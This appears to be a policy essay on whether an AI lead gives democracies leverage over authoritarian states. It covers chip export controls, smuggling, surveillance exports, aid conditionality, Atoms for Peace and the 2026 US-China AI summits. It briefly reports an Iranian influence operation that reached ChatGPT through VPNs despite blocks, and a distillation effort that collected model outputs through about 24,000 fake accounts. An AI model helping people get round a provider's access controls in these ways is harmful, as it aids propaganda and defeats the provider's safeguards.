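Officials can use American AI for propaganda even where ordinary people struggle to access it. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down one influence operation from Russia and one from Iran in October 2026. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the Iranian operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian, hid their location with VPNs and published under the names of seven invented journalists. Radio Farda reports that they placed nearly 100 articles in 12 online outlets. Blocking Iranian users did not stop the operators from using ChatGPT through VPNs, though OpenAI was later able to find them and close their accounts.

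### Citizens or states?

Konstantinos Komaitis, a longtime advocate of an open internet, argues that AI favours those in power far more than the internet did. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026), he writes that the early internet let people publish or build without permission and leave services they disliked, but the most powerful AI systems need so much data and computing power that a few companies decide what everyone else can do with them. If an open network could not protect democracy from monopolies and manipulation, he reasons, a centralised one cannot either. He puts the probability that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". He also fears that people who let AI choose their words and news will lose the habit of judging for themselves.

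Komaitis is right that control over AI is more concentrated. Malaysiakini's founders started a newspaper with about $9,000, which is too little to train a leading model. He acknowledges that open-source and local models give users more control but treats them as exceptions. This understates their value, because even a modest local model can translate a court judgment or explain a banned book. His "effectively zero" is a conviction rather than an estimate, and most of his examples concern companies such as TikTok and Google rather than police states.

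For people under authoritarian rule, it matters whether their own government controls a technology's central point, as well as how centralised the technology is. Iran's internet was never very decentralised at the border, where one state company carries most of the traffic. A chatbot on servers in California is also highly centralised, but Iranian police can't order its owner to hand over a user's questions. An Iranian user would be less safe with a domestic chatbot, even if many companies competed to offer one.

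On the evidence so far, AI probably favours states more than the early internet did. The internet helped citizens politically by connecting them, and governments took years to learn how to control it. Chatbots mainly help people one at a time, and China had rules for them within nine months of ChatGPT's release. States can also apply AI to cameras and message records they already have, even if the public doesn't adopt it. But this comparison is based on one strong study of facial recognition, several studies of what models refuse to answer, and very little evidence about what happens after citizens get access. A study like the research on 3G would compare places that gained access to chatbots at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

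The case for giving people access to AI holds even if AI helps their government more than it helps them. An authoritarian government can buy or build surveillance AI whether or not its citizens can use ChatGPT, so denying them access would take away help with translation, research and understanding the law without weakening the police.

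## Whether an AI lead gives democracies political leverage

Suppliers of AI have something to trade with governments because they can withhold access. Officials can stop a shipment of chips, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account. The United States could not withhold the internet's protocols from a government it disliked, because they were public and anyone could build a network with them.

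How much leverage an AI lead gives democracies depends on the product. Customers of a hosted model need the supplier's servers every day, so the supplier keeps control over access. A chip works for years after delivery, so the seller can only threaten to withhold repairs, software updates and future orders. A company can't take back an open-weight model after publishing it.

The United States also shares this control with its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The proposal suggests that Washington cannot count on their agreement.

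### Do the chip controls hold China back?

The United States began banning sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans suggesting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same, as long as Nvidia's doubled.

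Anthropic also cites an estimate that, with stronger controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, an 11-fold advantage equals 18 to 21 months of growth, which is within the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible. This conversion is rough because it assumes that computing power alone determines how good a model is and that nobody can copy a rival's work.

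The actual lead has been smaller. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. In 2025, it had estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were about three months behind. Anthropic blames the small gap on Chinese companies getting around the controls.

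Some companies smuggle AI chips into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade. In one large case, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

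Other companies rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use. Even the rules on sales caused confusion. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary is. Chinese companies may have been buying chips without licences for the previous 18 months, though officials disagree about whether the loophole ever existed.

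On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule on remote use that requires overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It is too early to know how well this works. Data centres would have to spot front companies, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese customers, is already suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

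Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is harder to police because no goods cross a border. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company can look for suspicious accounts, but if it sells access to its models worldwide, it still risks selling to a competitor. Every new foreign customer or data centre adds to this risk and to the risk of smuggling, so selling American AI widely makes it harder to keep it from China.

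### Do they speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics say the controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Both have reasons to exaggerate, since Huang wanted to sell more chips and Chinese commentators want Washington to drop the controls.

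China's response when Washington relaxed the controls is better evidence. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that chips with American licences were still not reaching China. A country that expects a supplier to cut it off may prefer a worse domestic chip now, and each Chinese order for Huawei chips helps Huawei improve.

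Defenders of the controls can point to complaints from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. Anthropic reports that executives at other leading Chinese companies have since said much the same. Anthropic also argues that Chinese substitutes can't catch up soon because the country's factories lack ASML's best machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

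The two sides are partly talking about different periods. A ban can slow Chinese companies for several years and also guarantee a market for the Chinese chips that eventually replace Nvidia's. Nobody knows how quickly China would have built its own chip industry without the controls, and Beijing was already funding one well before 2022. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls have made computing power scarcer in China, but weaker evidence that they have produced a large lead in models.

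### Surveillance AI does not need the frontier

Denying advanced AI to governments would most benefit the people those governments would otherwise watch more closely. But most surveillance systems now in use, like the one in Xinjiang, rely on older technology. A camera network needs software that matches faces against a database, which Chinese companies were selling years before ChatGPT.

In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found AI surveillance in use in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Just over half of the advanced democracies he studied used it too, so buying it doesn't by itself show that a government is repressive. Many of the governments that buy it, including some dictatorships, also face real crime problems.

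*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in US exports of the same technology or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. This suggests that some governments buy the systems to deal with protesters, though crime can rise along with unrest and may also explain the purchases. The study provides less evidence on whether these governments would have gone without the technology if China had refused to sell it.

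In October 2019 the United States restricted American exports to Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, and to several facial-recognition companies over their role in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to 89 billion in 2023, though most of its sales were in China and it might have grown faster without the restrictions.

At most, denying China frontier models might delay newer kinds of surveillance, such as systems that read millions of private messages and connect them with camera footage and bank records. Even this is uncertain, because governments can build such systems with open-weight models. Sorting messages into "political" and "harmless", for example, does not require a frontier model. Controls on frontier AI have a better chance of limiting uses that require the newest models, such as the most advanced cyberattacks.

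### How long leverage lasts

An AI lead gives democracies leverage only if their suppliers are willing to sell on political terms and the buyer has no good alternative. If democracies have an 18-month lead, but a rival can offer some government a good enough system after nine months, the democracies' leverage over that government lasts nine months, even though they still have the better system for another nine.

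Kenya is an example of what a government might do in that time. In November 1991 Western donors suspended new aid and demanded political and economic reforms. President Daniel arap Moi, who had ruled a one-party state, legalised opposition parties the next month. But ethnic violence and a divided opposition helped him win the multiparty election of December 1992 and another in 1997. His party did not lose power until December 2002, 11 years after the donors acted.

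The table compares various invented leads with what Kenya had done after the same number of months:

| AI lead | Good-enough substitute arrives after | Leverage lasts | What Kenya had done by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 18 months | 9 months | 9 months | Legalised opposition parties |
| 24 months | 9 months | 9 months | Legalised opposition parties |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | Legalised opposition parties, election a month away |
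| 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | Held an election, which the president won |

A longer lead helps only if it makes the buyer wait longer for a good enough substitute. Extending the lead from 18 to 24 months achieves nothing if that substitute still arrives after nine months. Every lead in the table is also far shorter than the 11 years Kenya took to change its government, and Kenya is a fairly favourable case, since Moi gave way within weeks and later left office peacefully.

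The table treats the offer as a single system, but the leaders would keep improving their AI, so they would always have something better to sell. Suppose that the best AI is worth $100 million a month to a government and the substitute is worth $90 million. Refusing the democracies' terms would cost that government $100 million a month at first, but only $10 million a month once the substitute is available. The democracies would still have some leverage then, but much too little to make a ruler risk losing power.

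Advocates can reply that this underestimates how fast AI will improve. If nine months of progress brings cures for major diseases, or cyberattacks that only the newest models can stop, a nine-month-old system isn't an adequate substitute. Corr expects benefits so great that democracies could ask for political reform as well as peace, and autocrats might lift censorship voluntarily to get them. This is possible, and the argument for bargaining is much stronger if progress is that fast. But a dictator might still refuse to risk prison for these benefits. Withholding cures would also hurt the dictator's subjects first, and democratic governments might find it hard to keep withholding them.

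### What political conditions on aid achieved

Donors have spent decades offering governments something valuable in return for reform. The political scientist Thad Dunning found in 2004 that aid to sub-Saharan Africa was associated with more democracy after the Cold War but not during it. He argued that Western donors could not credibly threaten to abandon a dictator while he could turn to the Soviet Union instead, and that the threat became credible once the Soviet Union was gone. Other changes in Africa at the same time could also explain the difference, but Kenya fits his account.

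China now offers an alternative again. A 2017 study by Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans to African countries that also received Chinese aid. Competition from China could likewise reduce the conditions attached to American AI. Asia Times reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A buyer can mention these offers to an American negotiator even if it prefers the American product.

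Political conditions worked best when the European Union offered membership in return. Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz compared 36 countries near the EU between 1988 and 2004 and found that conditions strongly affected democracy when countries had a real prospect of joining, and much less otherwise. Membership brought trade, money, the right to work across Europe and a vote in EU decisions, and no rival could offer anything similar. Countries also took years to qualify, so the EU could keep checking that they met its conditions.

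Even this offer did not always persuade the people in power. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks because Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar was governing undemocratically. He did not reform. The offer worked instead through the next year's election, because Slovakia was already free enough for voters to replace his government, and the country joined in 2004.

The EU also lost much of its leverage once countries had joined. Hungary became a member in 2004, and by 2019 Freedom House no longer rated it free. An AI supplier that sells a hosted service can keep more leverage, because it can threaten to switch off something the buyer depends on. If it has already delivered chips or model weights, it is more like the EU after enlargement, with much less left to withhold.

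### Atoms for Peace

Amodei models his bargain on Atoms for Peace, under which the United States gave other countries nuclear help from the 1950s. Recipients promised to use the help peacefully and accepted safeguards, but they did not promise to become democracies. They included Iran under the shah, apartheid South Africa, and Pakistan, which had military rulers for much of the period.

The bargain had mixed success in achieving its aim. In its 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that contained heavy water from the United States. Both suppliers had specified peaceful purposes, and India called the test a peaceful explosion. The United States also gave Iran its first research reactor, which began operating in 1967 and passed to a government hostile to Washington after the 1979 revolution.

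In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. He also found that suppliers often used this help to strengthen allies and weaken their enemies' influence. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) counters that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because such programmes expose a country to sanctions and make secret weapons work easier to detect. Fuhrmann studied assistance and Miller studied energy programmes, so their findings don't fully conflict.

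Miller's argument is encouraging for a bargain over how countries use AI, as long as somebody can inspect them. Data centres would be harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because the same chips can process both hospital scans and dissidents' messages. Inspectors could count the chips, but to learn what the chips compute they would need access to software that no police agency will want to show.

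Nothing in this history suggests that sharing a technology persuades rulers to give up power. The analogy supports Amodei's proposal to ask countries not to misuse AI or help his coalition's enemies, but not his proposal to promote democracy.

### What the current deals require

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in 2025, comes closest to putting the offer into practice. An October 2025 Federal Register notice requires companies proposing a package to name target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want. They must also comply with American export controls and end-user rules.

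Mondaq's *Commerce calls for proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists the criteria for choosing proposals as compliance with the programme's requirements, fit with the president's policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. None of these mentions elections, censorship or political prisoners. The Commerce Department has said since 2020 that it does consider human rights when deciding on ordinary export licences. That gives officials a reason to refuse a particular sale but doesn't commit any buyer to reform.

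Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, 2026), and in November the department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals without offering the full stack.

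In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A government gains no political leverage by approving a sale that would have happened without it.

The deals with Gulf monarchies have conditions, mostly about China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company. The department announced security and reporting requirements but no political ones, though Freedom House rates both countries Not Free.

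In exchange for American chips, the Emirates gave up a Chinese supplier, which cost them money but did not threaten the ruling families. American officials could reasonably think that keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands was the most they could achieve, and that demanding elections would have sent both countries to Huawei. If they were right, an AI lead brings alignment in foreign policy but very little political freedom. They did not publicly ask for more, so there is no way to tell whether they could have gotten it.

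### Buyers who want control

Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. They worry that this dependence would give the supplier political leverage. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source product from Germany.

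That dispute was over email at an international court based in a democracy. A government with more to fear from Washington would presumably draw a stronger conclusion, and even friendly governments might wonder what they would lose if relations worsened.

Full independence from foreign AI suppliers is very expensive. In September 2025 Swiss universities published Apertus, an open-weight model that anyone can run, but they trained it on a supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. Most countries can choose a foreign supplier for each layer of the technology, but few can avoid foreign suppliers entirely. Chip sellers therefore keep some leverage, though companies that sell models have much less.

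An American seller can win over a wary buyer by putting the data centre in the buyer's country and letting local engineers run it, but the seller then has less power to enforce limits on surveillance. If the buyer is a democracy with independent courts, it can enforce those limits itself, but in an autocracy there may be nobody else to do so.

### The talks with China in 2026

Anthropic expects a large lead to help the United States get China's cooperation on AI safety. The two governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026, while American models were ahead. Their first talks, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement on AI.

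Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at the White House in September, while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

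In November they met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails. China's own account, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither report describes a specific limit that either country accepted.

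This is some cooperation on safety, but it is hard to credit to the American lead, because in September China was asking for safeguards and the United States was resisting them. Perhaps Xi wanted safeguards because China was behind and hoped to slow the United States down, in which case the lead did matter. Or perhaps Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI for the same reasons as everyone else and would have wanted talks however advanced China's AI was.

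The talks also showed how much leverage China has. It supplies rare-earth minerals that American industry needs, and shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. A former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once, which analysts said gave Beijing leverage if Washington became tougher. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of Chinese retaliation weakened the controls meant to maintain the AI lead.

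Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators on both sides were coordinating the AI talks and expected them to center on export controls and the governance of models. That makes it easier to exchange chips for safety commitments. But bargaining over chips conflicts with denying them to China. China gains nothing on chips by making concessions if the United States will never sell it advanced ones, but selling them in return for concessions may help China catch up. Washington tightened its controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

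Political freedom hardly came up at the summits. The closest American demand was for the release of two Americans whom Washington considers wrongfully detained, and China had freed neither by 21 November. Washington's other demands included more purchases of American farm goods and easier access to rare earths. Because the American president did not publicly ask for greater freedom for Chinese citizens, the summits are poor evidence about whether an AI lead could secure it. They are better evidence of how a government uses its leverage when it has to weigh farm exports and minerals against Chinese citizens' rights.
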